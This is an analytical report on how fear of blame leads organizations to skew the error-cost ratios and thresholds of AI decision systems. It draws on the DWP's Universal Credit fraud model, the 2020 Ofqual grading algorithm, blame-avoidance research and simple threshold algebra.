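# How Blame Avoidance Distorts the Objectives Organizations Give AI Systems

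## How an organization sets an AI system's objective, and where blame comes in

Blame avoidance means acting to reduce the blame one expects, even if that makes the results of one's work worse. The term comes from the study of politicians and public officials. It matters for AI because an organization that builds or buys an AI system must decide how much each of the system's possible mistakes matters, and the people who decide may be blamed far more for one kind of mistake than for another. A fraud detector in the British benefits system illustrates this decision.

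Universal Credit is Britain's main benefit for people of working age. New claimants can ask for an advance, which they repay later, to cover the wait for their first regular payment. In 2020 the National Audit Office, Parliament's spending auditor, reported that the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) suspected about 100,000 fraudulent requests, worth between £98 million and £147 million (Trendall, 2026, *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?*). The department responded in part with a machine-learning model. *Universal Credit Advances Model* (DWP, 2025), an assessment of the model's fairness, explains that the model scores requests before any money goes out and that those it rates as high risk go to a member of staff, who approves or declines them. That person doesn't see the score or know whether the referral came from the model or a control sample. The department provided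 1.4 million advances in 2024–25, worth £0.8 billion.

The model outputs a probability of fraud, and somebody has to decide how high a probability is high enough to act on. That cut-off is the threshold. According to the legal magazine Counsel, staff review the claimants whose risk score is above it. A wrongful flag, or false positive, marks an honest claimant as a suspect. A missed case, or false negative, is a real fraud that the system fails to flag. A better model can make both errors rarer. With a given model, though, lowering the threshold catches more fraud but also holds up more honest people, and raising it does the reverse.

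The DWP publishes too little for outsiders to plot this trade-off for its model, but *A network and machine learning approach to detect Value Added Tax fraud* (2021) gives numbers for a different detector, which ranks Bulgarian taxpayers by their probability of VAT fraud. A hit is a taxpayer who entered the revenue agency's list of risky cases, not necessarily a proven fraudster. The two right-hand columns are calculated from the paper's rounded counts.

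| Taxpayers flagged | Hits | Wrongful flags | Extra wrongful flags per extra hit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 40 | 10 | 0.25 |
| 200 | 100 | 100 | 1.5 |
| 500 | about 120 | about 380 | about 14 |
| 2,000 | about 140 | about 1,860 | about 74 |

The agency was auditing 500 taxpayers when the paper came out. Going to 2,000 would find some twenty more, at the price of nearly 1,500 audits of people who do not belong on the list. Whether that is a good bargain depends on the error-cost ratio, meaning the cost given to one missed case divided by the cost given to one wrongful flag. An agency that went ahead would be acting as though a missed case were at least 74 times as bad as a wrongful flag, even if nobody there had ever thought of the number 74. The ratio that would make an observed threshold the right one is the implied ratio. (If the model's probabilities are accurate, a short formula turns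 any ratio into a threshold; the higher the ratio, the lower the threshold.)

Only part of the error profile for the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) model is public. A full profile would give the rates of both mistakes, overall and by group. In *DWP Public Accounts Committee Hearing*, a letter to MPs, the department's top official reports that staff rejected about 7,000 flagged requests in three years, which saved less than £5 million (Schofield, 2025). The fairness assessment omits the number of flagged requests that staff approved, which would be the count of wrongful flags. In the tool's official transparency record, *Universal Credit Advances Model*, the department withholds the scale of use under an exemption meant to protect crime prevention. The department does report that the model's flags find fraud 2.9 times as often as a random sample does. This shows that the model beats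 chance, but not what share of its flags are wrong.

Non-UK nationals were 2.27 times as likely as UK nationals to be flagged, and their flags were no more likely to be correct, so they received more than twice as many wrongful flags per request for an advance. The Department for Work and Pensions counts a flag as correct when the reviewer refuses the advance, even if the claimant was honest and the reviewer misjudged them too.

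### Where the objective gets set

The threshold is the most visible of the choices that determine what an AI system pursues, which together make up its objective specification. *Key Considerations for the Responsible Development and Fielding of Artificial Intelligence* (Horvitz, Young and colleagues, 2021) describes the technical "encodings of objectives, utilities, and tradeoffs" through which an organization's values reach the behavior of its systems. This encoding happens in at least seven places, and little of it looks like a moral decision at the time.

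One choice is which outcome the model predicts. Nobody has a list of true frauds to train on. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) used older claims that an investigator had already judged to be fraud or not, according to its *DWP Data Protection Impact Assessment*, so its model predicts investigators' verdicts, including the mistaken ones. Training also needs a weight for each kind of error. A developer might make one missed fraud count as much as ten wrongful flags, but standard software counts them equally by default. Keeping that default is also a choice, and an odd one where fraud is rare, because a model that flags nobody would get nearly every case right.

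The organization then sets the threshold, which may simply reflect the number of staff, as Bulgaria's 500 audits suggest. Managers also judge the whole operation by performance targets. The DWP has committed itself to £14.6 billion of gross savings from its work on fraud, error and debt up to 2030–31, according to UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026). Because the savings are gross, a wrongful flag subtracts nothing from them. Lilian Greenwood gave the figure on the department's behalf in reply to an MP who had asked how many claims AI models had referred for investigation each year since 2023, and what proportion investigators had upheld. She gave no counts, but said the department does not use such models to refer claims "directly for fraud investigation", which does not rule out a model that refers requests to staff for review.

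Other parts of the objective lie outside the model. An organization decides whether staff check a flag against other records before anyone contacts the claimant. Britain's tax authority dropped its check against payroll records before it suspended child benefit payments in 2025, according to the National Audit Office's *HMRC must apply lessons from innovative attempts to reduce Child Benefit fraud*. The organization must also decide whether to keep paying or suspend payments while a case is still uncertain. "We used to suspend all the cases and now we don't suspend," the DWP official Neil Couling told MPs in January 2024, as Big Issue's *DWP should never use AI to suspend benefit claims, experts insist* reported. The model's scores can be identical under both rules, but the harm of a wrongful flag differs. Under the old rule, a wrongly flagged claimant could lose an income, for months in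 some cases that a campaigner described to the magazine.

A large language model's objective can be written in ordinary prose. In 2025 Sahil Lavingia, a software engineer at the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting team, wrote instructions for a model to pick out "munchable" contracts, meaning ones fit to cancel, at the Department of Veterans Affairs. ProPublica obtained the instructions and found that they left key terms undefined. The model flagged contracts for the department's internet service and for maintaining the ceiling lifts that staff use to move patients. It had failed to extract any information about the lift contract. Lavingia and his colleagues had revised the instructions after earlier runs, and every clarification that addressed a past error was about contracts the model had failed to flag. He guessed that someone at DOGE had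 thought an earlier version wasn't aggressive enough.

That is a clear example of one-sided correction, though blame is not the only possible explanation. The president had ordered a review of all the contracts within 30 days, Lavingia said he lacked time and proper tools, and he expected other people to vet the list before anyone canceled anything.

### The organization's double role

Economists call a person who delegates a task the principal and the person who carries it out the agent, who may have different goals. Writers on AI have borrowed these terms. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) describes the standard case of a misaligned AI system as one whose objective function is "poorly or incompletely defined", so that the system pursues something other than what its principal wants.

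An organization that deploys an AI system is the system's principal, because it specifies what the system should do. It is also an agent of the public, whose money it spends and whose claims it decides. Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, distinguish direct alignment, which concerns whether a system accomplishes the goals of the entity operating it, from social alignment, which concerns its effects on larger groups or on society. A fraud detector can be directly aligned but socially misaligned if managers, wanting above all to avoid a fraud scandal, set its threshold low enough to make one unlikely. The detector then works as intended, and better engineering would only make it serve the wrong objective more reliably. Korinek and Balwit look to governance for problems of social alignment and to more robust implementation for problems of direct alignment.

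Two legal scholars, Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, bring blame into the picture. They treat public agencies as agents of the public because they exercise delegated authority, and private firms likewise where the law gives them public duties, as it does in lending, housing and employment. Such agents may shirk, putting little effort into decisions whose quality outsiders cannot judge. They may also over-invest in eliminating the errors "most likely to be noticed or blamed on them" and neglect the others. A released defendant who reoffends damages reputations, while unnecessary detention is common and hard to see. (The article names errors from the standpoint of the person judged, so its "false negative" is a wrongful flag.)

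Cofone and Strandburg add that automation does not remove this temptation, but moves the discretion to the people who design, develop or buy the system. If they are right, the place to look for blame avoidance is the system's specification, which is written before caseworkers handle any cases. But their argument is based on incentives, and only evidence can show how often organizations actually behave this way.

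### The claim and its rivals

This report examines the claim that organizations often weigh errors by the blame each would bring them, when they should weigh them by the harm each does. The claim assumes asymmetric accountability, meaning that people notice and punish one kind of error much more than the other. Some of the conditions for this exist in benefit fraud detection. Auditors publish the total for missed cases and MPs ask about it, whereas someone whose advance came a day late has little to complain about and probably doesn't know why it was late. Negativity bias, the public's tendency to react more strongly to failures than to successes, may increase the asymmetry.

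The DWP's history does not show whether blame avoidance shaped its model. The model followed a damaging audit report, but that report concerned a suspected loss of around £100 million, which the department would have wanted to stop even if it cared nothing for its reputation. The department also faces pressure from claimants and elected representatives. Couling said it stopped suspending flagged cases after feedback from both groups. In November 2026, IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reported that the department was testing another model, to choose which claims staff should review, amid concerns about bias, transparency and the stress on claimants.

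Several other causes could make an objective equally lopsided. The simplest is that the harms really are unequal. *Urgent Journal Messages*, from the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), describes another of the department's models, which picks out messages from claimants that may indicate a risk of harm. The model handles two million messages a month and marks as urgent those that score above "the chosen threshold", according to PublicTechnology's *DWP deploys algorithm for UC journals to detect risk of harm* (2025). A missed message may come from somebody in danger, while a wrongful flag takes up a minute or two of a case manager's time, so hardly anyone would want to weight the two errors equally. Even the advances model may deserve a lopsided ratio. It saves roughly £700 or less per rejected request, while the median wait for flagged claimants whom staff then approve is one day longer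 than for others, though the median doesn't capture the much longer waits that a few face.

Financial targets can have the same effect as blame. The British Treasury and Cabinet Office usually expect a return of at least three to one on fraud and error work, according to the National Audit Office's *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026). An agency under such a rule has reason to seek savings whether or not anyone would blame it for the losses. A shortage of staff or data is another possible cause, and probably a common one. Schofield told MPs that the DWP has no random enquiry programme for advances, so it cannot give precise figures for the fraud it is trying to stop. Too few flagged claimants answered its optional equality questions for the DWP to test the model on any legally protected characteristic except age.

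Another possible explanation is indifference. People who are wrongly flagged may be poor, foreign or few, and an organization may give their losses little weight because they have little power to object. This differs from blame avoidance because no one is acting out of fear. The DWP's figures for non-UK nationals would fit indifference, but they would fit an accident of the training data equally well. It is also possible that no one made a decision. A developer may leave the software's default equal weights and 50 percent cut-off unchanged, so that the system goes into service with a balance nobody wanted.

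Unlike the alternatives, the blame-avoidance explanation predicts that the balance of errors will shift when the chance of blame changes, even if the harms, budget, staff and software stay the same.

An objective is distorted when the weights an organization chose differ from those the harms would justify, so unequal weights are not a distortion in themselves. A ratio of 50 to 1 is right where a missed case does fifty times the harm of a wrongful flag, but ten times too high where it does five times the harm. Equal weights would be wrong in both cases. An organization that fears a wrongful accusation more than a loss can also set the ratio too low. Measuring the gap requires the threshold, which can be used to work out the implied ratio, and an estimate of the two harms. The estimate is harder to get because it requires measuring a day's delay, a month without income and a pound of public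 money on a single scale.

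## What political science says about blame avoidance

Most research on blame avoidance builds on an argument about elections. In *The Politics of Blame Avoidance*, Weaver (1986) starts from negativity bias, by which he means that voters are more sensitive to real or potential losses than to gains. A politician who wants to stay in office therefore has more to lose from an unpopular act than to gain from a popular one, and puts avoiding blame ahead of claiming credit.

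As a result, politicians reject some worthwhile policies. Suppose a reform would make a million people £100 a year better off and another million £60 a year worse off. The country would gain £40 million a year overall. But if voters feel a loss twice as strongly as a gain, the losers would react as though they had lost £120 each, which is more than the £100 each winner gains, so a politician who cares only about votes would reject the reform.

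Weaver lists several strategies that follow from this. A politician can keep a risky question off the agenda, pass the buck by leaving the decision to somebody else, find a scapegoat when things go wrong, or jump on the bandwagon by deserting an unpopular position in time. Politicians even give up discretion they could have used to win credit. When a legislature ties pensions to prices by a fixed formula, its members lose the yearly chance to announce a rise, but they no longer have to vote on how much pensioners should lose to inflation. An algorithm that applies a fixed rule could similarly spare officials from having to make unpopular decisions themselves.

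Political opponents strengthen the incentive to avoid blame. In *Policy Leadership and the Blame Trap*, Weaver (2013) writes that negative messages about opponents increasingly dominate American policymaking as well as campaigns, and that they usually lead to stalemate.

### Do voters punish losses more than they reward gains?

Elections for US governors give some support to Weaver's premise. In *Negative Voters?*, Lockwood and Rockey (2020) compared the change in each county's unemployment rate over the two years before the election year with the incumbent party's share of the county's vote, fitting separate lines for rises and falls in unemployment. Rises were associated with a marked loss of votes, while falls had at most a weak effect. They also cite a Danish study by Nannestad and Paldam, who found that support for the government was about three times as sensitive to a worsening economy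 as to an improving one.

Lockwood and Rockey then built the bias into a model of two competing parties, in which voters give losses, measured from the status quo, more weight than equal gains. Under some conditions, one party keeps the existing policy even when circumstances change slightly. The model also predicts that incumbents will respond less than challengers when voters' preferences shift. Data on elections to the House of Representatives from 1980 to 2012 fit that prediction, though Lockwood and Rockey accept that other theories might also explain the data. If public agencies behave similarly, a threshold will be hard to raise or lower once it has been in use for a while, because any change creates new losers.

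*News, Politics, and Negativity* (Soroka and McAdams, 2015) tested for negativity bias by measuring physical reactions to television news. Sixty-three people watched the news while sensors recorded their heart rate and skin conductance, which rises with sweating. Everyone first saw a dull item about the Toronto Film Festival, then six stories drawn at random from a set of four positive and four negative ones, all from real Canadian broadcasts. The negative stories produced stronger and longer reactions. This helps explain why news is so negative, but the sensors measured arousal, and a viewer can react strongly to a murder report without blaming the government for the murder.

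Not everyone accepts the electoral findings. Kernell argued in 1977 that a president's unpopularity affects midterm votes much more than popularity does. Soroka and McAdams note that Hinckley, Cover and Born all contested such results and offered other explanations for why presidents' parties regularly lose seats at midterms. Researchers also disagree about whether negative advertising wins votes.

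There is some evidence of the same asymmetry inside government, a setting closer to that of the people who commission algorithms. Don Moynihan and Poul Nielsen found that elected officials who saw performance data became more willing to hold bureaucrats responsible, but only when the data suggested poor performance, according to The Mandarin's *Politicians happy to blame public servants — but not so keen on praise*. Managers who answer to such officials therefore have more to lose from a bad year than to gain from a good one.

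However, even a strong negativity bias does not determine which error that manager will fear more, because a wrongful flag and a missed case are both failures. The bias explains why nobody thanks an agency for the thousands of claims it handles correctly, but not why one kind of failure would bring more blame than the other. Hood and Rothstein's *Business Risk Management in Government* mentions the common accusation that public servants, especially regulators, prefer errors of commission to errors of omission, meaning they would rather step in unnecessarily than fail to step in when needed. But it also points readers to a contrasting view. There is no general law about which error officials fear more, and the answer depends on who notices an error and who complains.

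### Three ways to avoid blame, and what each could do to an algorithm

*Fighting Fires in Testing Times* (Hood, Jennings and colleagues, 2007) sorts the blame-avoidance strategies described in a scattered literature into three kinds. Each kind could affect an AI system.

Policy strategies come closest to the objective itself. Officials choose policies or procedures that remove their discretion or attract the least criticism. Times Higher Education's *The Blame Game* (2011), a review of Christopher Hood's book of that name, describes officials who choose a second-best policy that is unlikely to embarrass them over the best one, which has a small chance of going badly wrong. In a fraud detector, such a defensive decision could mean setting the threshold so low that the detector would already have flagged almost any fraud that later reached the newspapers.

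Agency strategies move formal responsibility to someone else. A department can buy its model from a contractor, hand the task to a body that ministers don't directly control, or require a member of staff to approve every refusal. Staff review may be a safeguard, but if the department can blame the reviewer for every wrongful refusal, the people who set the model's threshold have less reason to worry about how many honest claimants they send for review.

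Presentational strategies use spin, excuses or justifications to influence what the public sees and how people judge it. The choice of statistics can do this too. The DWP left the number of wrongful flags out of its published figures and, whatever its reason, critics rarely blame a manager for errors that outsiders can't count.

Hood and colleagues point out that agency and policy strategies can deflect blame only if they are in place before a crisis, whereas officials can still turn to presentational strategies afterwards. Hinterleitner and Sager (2016) similarly distinguish anticipatory from reactive blame avoidance. Specifying an AI system's objective is anticipatory, because the organization chooses the system's threshold before it knows which case will go wrong.

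It is uncertain whether blame-avoidance strategies work. Times Higher Education quotes Hood as admitting that nothing approaching a systematic test exists. This uncertainty matters less for the design of an algorithm, because an official who expects a low threshold to protect them from blame will choose it even if that expectation is mistaken.

In *Risk and government*, Hood argues that fear of blame is not always harmful and that only "the wrong sort of blame-avoidance" should be discouraged. An agency that fears headlines about false accusations may test its model for bias, keep better records and check flags before stopping anyone's payments. If the agency had been ignoring the harm of wrongful flags, this fear would bring its error-cost ratio closer to the right value.

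### Risk to the public and risk to the organization

Weaver wrote about people who want votes, but many of the people who commission algorithms never stand for election, so a theory about organizations fits them better. In *A theory of risk colonisation*, Rothstein, Huber and Gaskell (2006) distinguish societal risk, the harm to the public that an agency exists to reduce, from institutional risk, the threat to the agency's own standing, budget or leaders if it fails.

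No agency can prevent every harm, and demands for transparency and accountability expose failures that might once have stayed hidden. Institutional risk can therefore grow even if society becomes no more dangerous. Agencies respond by describing more of their work as risk management, because stating risks as probabilities lets them acknowledge in advance that they will sometimes fail. An agency that promised to catch 90 percent of frauds can defend itself when the other 10 percent go undetected. Rothstein and colleagues call the spread of this approach risk colonization. It can reinforce itself, because each new procedure for controlling a societal risk is something else the agency can get wrong.

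According to the theory, an agency can leave a threshold at the level the harms justify if it has won public acceptance for a certain rate of missed cases. Otherwise, every missed case is a potential scandal, and the agency has a reason to keep lowering the threshold.

Hood and Rothstein worried about a related problem, governments copying risk management from business. Business risk management is designed to identify what might damage the company. A department that copies it may end up protecting itself and pushing risks onto whichever public body is politically weakest, even if another could handle them better. It may also publish less about its own errors, which makes them harder to learn from. Performance measures can do similar damage. Hood and Rothstein cite Peter Blau's classic study of American welfare agencies that encouraged clients to stay dependent because this raised the agencies'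 ratings.

Michael Power, a professor of accounting at the London School of Economics, extended the argument beyond the state. *The risk management of everything* describes a shift from primary risks to secondary ones, in which professions and insurers, as well as governments, increasingly protect themselves from blame and financial penalties. In *Risky business*, Power writes that if everything can threaten a reputation, protecting it means managing everything. An organization that thinks this way has no obvious place to stop when it lowers a threshold, because even a trivial missed case could end up in the newspapers.

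### How a scandal turns into a rule

*Blame games in the political sphere* counts a controversy as a scandal or a failure only after people have made it a political issue, so a mistake's size alone does not make it a scandal. The paper classifies the chaotic launch of Healthcare.gov, the American health insurance website, as a controversial event.

Hood and colleagues followed two British exam crises through that stage. In Scotland in 2000, a newly merged exam authority produced missing or faulty results for 16,748 of about 147,000 candidates. In England in 2002, exam boards had moved some grade boundaries too far on A-levels, the exams that decide university entry. Regrading raised the overall grades of 1,945 candidates out of 258,000. So the Scottish failure affected about one candidate in nine and the English one fewer than one in a hundred, yet it was the English education minister who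 resigned. (The Scottish crisis did get more press coverage, and nobody knew the English numbers while the row was at its height.)

The researchers scored about 100 days of stories in six newspapers on a "blame thermometer" and estimated whether each ministerial response changed the next day's reading. They expected ministers to deny the problem first, then admit it while denying responsibility, and accept both only when they had to. The ministers' responses loosely followed that order. Ministers took 14 days in Scotland and 18 in England to make a full admission.

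Nothing the Scottish ministers did made a detectable difference to the level of blame, but seven of the twelve responses in England did. Blame rose after two early rebuttals and fell after five other responses, four of which combined an admission with an apology or a remedy. Twelve responses in a single crisis are limited evidence, but the pattern is consistent with the survey experiments in Miller and Reeves's *Pass the Buck or the Buck Stops Here?* (2022), which found that leaders who accept blame in a crisis keep more support than those who deflect it.

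Officials who want to avoid blame are therefore tempted to adopt a visible remedy, and the obvious one is a rule against the error that has just made the news. Britain's Dangerous Dogs Act is a well-known case of this scandal-driven policy. After widely reported attacks on people in 1991, Parliament rushed through a ban on pit bull terriers and a few other types, and at first courts had to order the destruction of dogs whose owners broke it. The ban covered placid dogs of the listed types but not dangerous dogs of other breeds. Six years later Parliament gave the courts discretion to spare dogs that posed no danger. According to a British Academy memoir of Hood, he and his co-authors used the Act to study why regulation fails.

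An agency that uses an algorithm can react the same way without legislation. After missing one notorious case, it can lower the algorithm's threshold in an afternoon, although one case provides almost no evidence of how many innocent people the new threshold will flag.

Whether an error becomes a scandal depends partly on whom it hurts. In *Social Construction of Target Populations* (1993), the political scientists Anne Schneider and Helen Ingram sorted the groups that policies affect by their political power and public image. For example, small businesses have both power and sympathy, big corporations have power but attract resentment, children have sympathy but little power, and criminals have neither. Officials gain politically by giving benefits to powerful, well-liked groups. They can also impose burdens on weak, disliked groups at little political risk, because those groups can't retaliate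 and other voters approve.

A fraud detector that flags an innocent person temporarily puts them in the worst of these positions. They may already be poor, and now they also look like a cheat. Complaints from suspected cheats get little attention, whereas a fraudster who got away with it makes an easy story about wasted taxes. That would explain which error draws more blame, a question negativity bias leaves open. It also makes blame avoidance hard to distinguish from indifference, since an agency may neglect the wrongly accused because nobody will blame it for doing so. The difference shows only if the group gains a hearing, as happened when the Dutch benefits scandal brought down a government in 2021. An agency that fears blame should then change course quickly, while an indifferent one would first have to be made to care.

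### The exam algorithm of 2020

Exam candidates are numerous and attract public sympathy, and in England in 2020 they got a grading algorithm withdrawn within days. After the pandemic stopped that summer's exams, Gavin Williamson, the education secretary, directed Ofqual, the exams regulator, to keep the distribution of grades as similar as possible to that of earlier years. Teachers submitted a grade for each student and ranked the students in each subject. Because the teachers' grades were generous overall, Ofqual's algorithm used only the rankings for most classes and assigned grades from a distribution based largely on the school's past results. A student near the bottom of the ranking could get a poor grade mainly because earlier students at the school had done badly.

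If an undeserved high grade counts as a missed case and a deserved grade marked down counts as a wrongful flag, the design did more to prevent missed cases. Fear of blame may have contributed, since the British press complains about grade inflation most summers. Hood and colleagues suggest a similar motive for the crisis of 2002, which began after the exam boards interpreted a meeting with their regulator as pressure to hold down the number of top grades. But there is also a good reason to keep grades steady, because universities and employers compare applicants from different years, and inflation makes the comparison unfair.

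On results day, 13 August, about 39 percent of A-level grades came out lower than teachers had proposed. The Conversation reported that tens of thousands of school-leavers had results downgraded and missed out on their first-choice university. Williamson blamed Ofqual, which he said had repeatedly reassured him of the algorithm's "robustness and fairness". The outcry continued, even though Ofqual should have made a good scapegoat because it is legally separate from the government and few people knew what it did. On 17 August the government gave students their teachers' grades wherever those were higher.

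Blame had grown a great deal in those four days, though the harm had hardly changed and Ofqual had known beforehand how many grades it was lowering. The losers were now identifiable teenagers who had lost university places, and their parents and the newspapers were on their side. The blame-avoidance explanation predicts this kind of shift, but the case does not isolate the effect of blame. Scrutiny also revealed real faults, such as the algorithm's greater reliance on teachers' grades in small classes, which are more common in private schools, and some of the reversal may have been a response to those faults.

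The new balance also had losers, because many more students than usual now had the grades for top universities. An article in The Conversation predicted that deferred places would mean stiffer competition for the next year's applicants, and that less selective universities would lose students and perhaps staff. Hardly anyone protested on behalf of those applicants, who didn't yet know which of them would lose out.

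### Inferring motive from conduct

None of these researchers observed anyone choosing a threshold for an algorithm. Most of their work predates the use of machine learning in government, and much of it concerns ministers and senior officials. An algorithm's weights may instead be set by a data scientist or a middle manager. Studies that begin with a public crisis also leave out organizations that feared blame and quietly avoided it.

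A more basic difficulty is that this literature mostly infers motive from conduct. Hood and colleagues said that officeholders accepting responsibility straight away would count against their theory. The Scottish exam authority came close to this when it admitted responsibility from the outset and its chief executive resigned on the third day. It is harder to say what would count against a claim of anticipatory blame avoidance. A low threshold for flagging fraud looks the same whether the person who set it feared bad press or believed that a missed fraud does more harm than a false alarm.

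## Models of how blame changes the balance of errors

A threshold determines how much weight the system gives to each error, whatever the motive for choosing it, and simple algebra is enough to calculate that weight from the threshold. The same algebra shows how far an agency would move its threshold if it counted blame when it should count harm.

### From a ratio to a threshold and back

Suppose a model gives a claim a probability *p* of being fraudulent. Flagging the claim is a mistake if the claim is honest, which has a probability of 1 − *p*. Passing it is a mistake if it is fraudulent, which has a probability of *p*. Let a wrongful flag cost 1 and a missed case cost *r*, the error-cost ratio. The expected cost of flagging is then 1 − *p*, and the expected cost of passing is *r* × *p*. Flagging is cheaper when *r* × *p* exceeds 1 − *p*, which happens when

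*p* > 1 / (1 + *r*)

An agency that thinks the two errors are equally bad should therefore flag only claims that are more likely than not to be fraudulent. At a ratio of 10, the threshold falls to 1/11, or about 9 percent, and at a ratio of 50 it falls to about 2 percent. Conversely, a threshold *t* implies a ratio of (1 − *t*) / *t*, so an agency that flags every claim with more than a 5 percent chance of fraud is acting as though one missed case were as bad as 19 wrongful flags.

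Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, derives a more general version, which also puts a value on correct decisions. In his example, a bank that refuses an honest card payment loses $20 because it annoys the customer, and one that refuses a fraudulent payment gains $20 because it may prevent further fraud. Approving a fraud costs the whole sum, while approving an honest payment earns 2 percent of it. If forgone gains are included, approving a fraudulent $50 purchase costs 3.3 times as much as refusing an honest one, so the bank should refuse when the chance of fraud passes 23 percent. For a $1,000 purchase the ratio is 25.5 and the threshold is just under 4 percent. Even without any blame, then, the bank should refuse many large payments that are probably honest.

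Only the ratio matters. If a scandal made an agency take both errors twice as seriously, its threshold would stay where it was.

Inferring a ratio from a real system's threshold is less reliable than the algebra suggests. The formula assumes calibrated probabilities, meaning that about 9 in every 100 claims scored at 9 percent are fraudulent. Teaching slides from LMU Munich apply the formula to German loan applications. For one popular algorithm, the threshold with the lowest cost in practice was well away from the theoretical one. The slides suggest trying several thresholds on data that the model hasn't seen.

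Developers can also set the ratio through the training data, where it is harder to see. Standard algorithms use a threshold of 50 percent, and developers who want a different balance often discard some of the common cases or duplicate the rare ones. Elkan proves a formula for how many to discard. To make a system with a 50 percent threshold behave as if the threshold were 1/11, the developer should keep a tenth of the honest claims. Anyone who then found the 50 percent threshold in the system's documentation would infer that the agency weighed the errors equally, when it had weighed them ten to one. Elkan recommends changing the threshold instead of the training data for technical reasons, but doing so also lets an outsider find the ratio.

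### Putting blame into the ratio

An agency that cares only about blame will replace the cost of each error with the blame it expects from it. That is the chance that the error comes to light multiplied by the penalty if it does:

blame ratio = (chance a missed case surfaces × penalty) / (chance a wrongful flag surfaces × penalty)

Suppose 20 percent of missed cases become public, and each of those brings the agency 10 units of blame, counting hostile questions, lost budget or lost jobs. Only 4 percent of wrongful flags become public, and each of those brings 5 units. The expected blame is then 2 units for a missed case and 0.2 for a wrongful flag, a ratio of 10 to 1, even if the two errors do the public the same harm. Most of this imbalance comes from visibility, because missed cases are five times as likely to become public but bring only twice as much blame when they do.

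Few officials care only about blame. If each error does 1 unit of harm and an official counts harm and blame equally, the ratio is (1 + 2) / (1 + 0.2), or 2.5, and the threshold is 29 percent, still far below the 50 percent that equal harms would justify. A harsher climate distorts this official's decisions more, even if it raises both penalties in proportion. Doubling both would raise the ratio to about 3.6, because blame would make up more of each total.

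In an invented example of how such a shift affects claimants, an agency receives 100,000 claims, of which 2,000 are fraudulent, and considers two thresholds for the same model.

| | Threshold of 1/2 | Threshold of 1/11 |
|---|---|---|
| Frauds caught | 800 | 1,800 |
| Missed cases | 1,200 | 200 |
| Wrongful flags | 490 | 7,840 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 62% | 19% |
| Total cost if the errors count equally | 1,690 | 8,040 |
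| Total cost if a missed case counts ten times as much | 12,490 | 9,840 |

If the errors are equally harmful, the lower threshold does nearly five times as much damage as the higher one. But if the agency weights the errors by the blame ratio of 10, the lower threshold appears to do about a fifth less damage.

With the chances of exposure given above, the higher threshold would produce about 240 exposed missed cases and 20 exposed wrongful flags. The lower threshold would produce 40 and about 314. Lowering the threshold would therefore expose more of the agency's errors but bring it less blame, because an exposed missed case draws more blame than an exposed wrongful flag.

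The 19 percent in the table would be acceptable if a missed fraud really did ten times the harm of a false accusation. That is one reason Cofone and Strandburg treat a lopsided error profile as grounds for demanding an explanation, not as proof of self-interest. Putting 19 percent into the formula as if it were the threshold gives a ratio of about 4, when the agency is using 10. This is because the 19 percent is an average that includes some very suspicious claims, while the ratio depends on the least suspicious claim that the agency still flags. To estimate the ratio, an auditor would need results for claims just above the threshold.

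This analysis treats blame as a fixed amount per error, which is surely too simple. The first notorious fraud may end a career, while the fortieth obscure one draws no comment.

### Overseers who hear only one side

The chances of exposure in that calculation were assumed. Two economists have modeled what might determine them, and their models show that selective exposure can make an agency too lenient as easily as too harsh.

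*The Limits of Bureaucratic Efficiency* (Prendergast, 2003) models an official who decides whether to grant a benefit. Half of the applicants deserve it. The official's information is right with probability *q*. Applicants know whether they deserve the benefit but want it either way, so they complain if they are wrongly refused and keep quiet if they get it by mistake. The official's superior can investigate any case, at a cost, and penalizes the official if the investigation finds a mistake.

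An official who is right 90 percent of the time may grant a benefit even when her information points to a refusal. If she refuses, there is a 10 percent chance that she is wrong and a complaint follows. Granting the benefit is probably a mistake, but nobody will complain, and her superior will find out only by checking approvals at random. Suppose the superior investigates every complaint and 10 percent of approvals, which is the efficient amount of checking in one version of the model. The official then faces a 10 percent chance of a penalty if she refuses and a 9 percent chance (90 percent times 10 percent) if she grants the benefit, so she grants it.

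A superior who understands this can remedy it by ignoring some justified complaints and checking more approvals that nobody has complained about. Either change makes an honest refusal safer for the official. Prendergast also shows that it can make sense to slow decisions down, because an official who is more certain of her decision has less to fear from a complaint. The result resembles the slow, unresponsive bureaucracy that people often complain about, and on average it refuses more people than it would if officials could be trusted to say no without these measures. Fear of complaints thus makes the individual official too generous, while the organization's attempt to correct her works against applicants.

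If a flag is a decision against the client, Prendergast's model predicts too few flags whenever the flagged person is the only one who can complain. He limits the model to situations in which the people hurt by leniency don't know about it or are too poorly organized to object. One of his examples is an unemployment benefit paid to someone who shouldn't get it. This seems to conflict with the idea that benefit agencies fear missed fraud most, but he had in mind individual cases, which taxpayers don't know about. Once an auditor publishes a national total for fraud, taxpayers' interests are strongly represented. If claimants also don't know that an AI system has flagged them, they can't complain, and the bias shifts toward too many flags.

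Leaver (2007), in *Bureaucratic Minimal Squawk Behavior*, gets a similar result from reputation alone. A regulator must decide whether to be tough or generous to an electricity company. Toughness is right if the company's costs are low, and generosity is right if they are high. Some regulators are better than others at judging the costs. Each knows how good she is, but her peers and future employers can only infer it from her record. The company knows its costs and announces that it will publicize them after a tough decision but say nothing after a generous one.

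Suppose, using invented numbers, that able regulators read the costs correctly 90 percent of the time and weak ones 60 percent, that half of all regulators are able, and that observers expect every regulator to act on her reading. After a tough decision that turns out right, observers put the chance that the regulator is able at 60 percent. After one that turns out wrong, they put it at 20 percent. A generous decision leaves their estimate at 50 percent. If an able regulator is tough, she can expect that estimate to average 56 percent. A weak one can expect only 44 percent, so she has a reason to be generous even when she thinks the company's costs are low. If she cares enough about her reputation, she will sometimes do so. She won't always do so, because observers would then conclude that any tough regulator must be able, and she could improve her reputation by being tough.

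Leaver's model can also produce the opposite bias. If the people who can expose mistakes speak up only after generous decisions, weak regulators become too tough. If they expose every mistake, or none, the bias disappears. The bias therefore comes from one-sided exposure, at least as long as observers judge both mistakes equally harshly. An agency penalized ten times as heavily for a missed case as for a false alarm would still lean toward flagging, even if every mistake were exposed.

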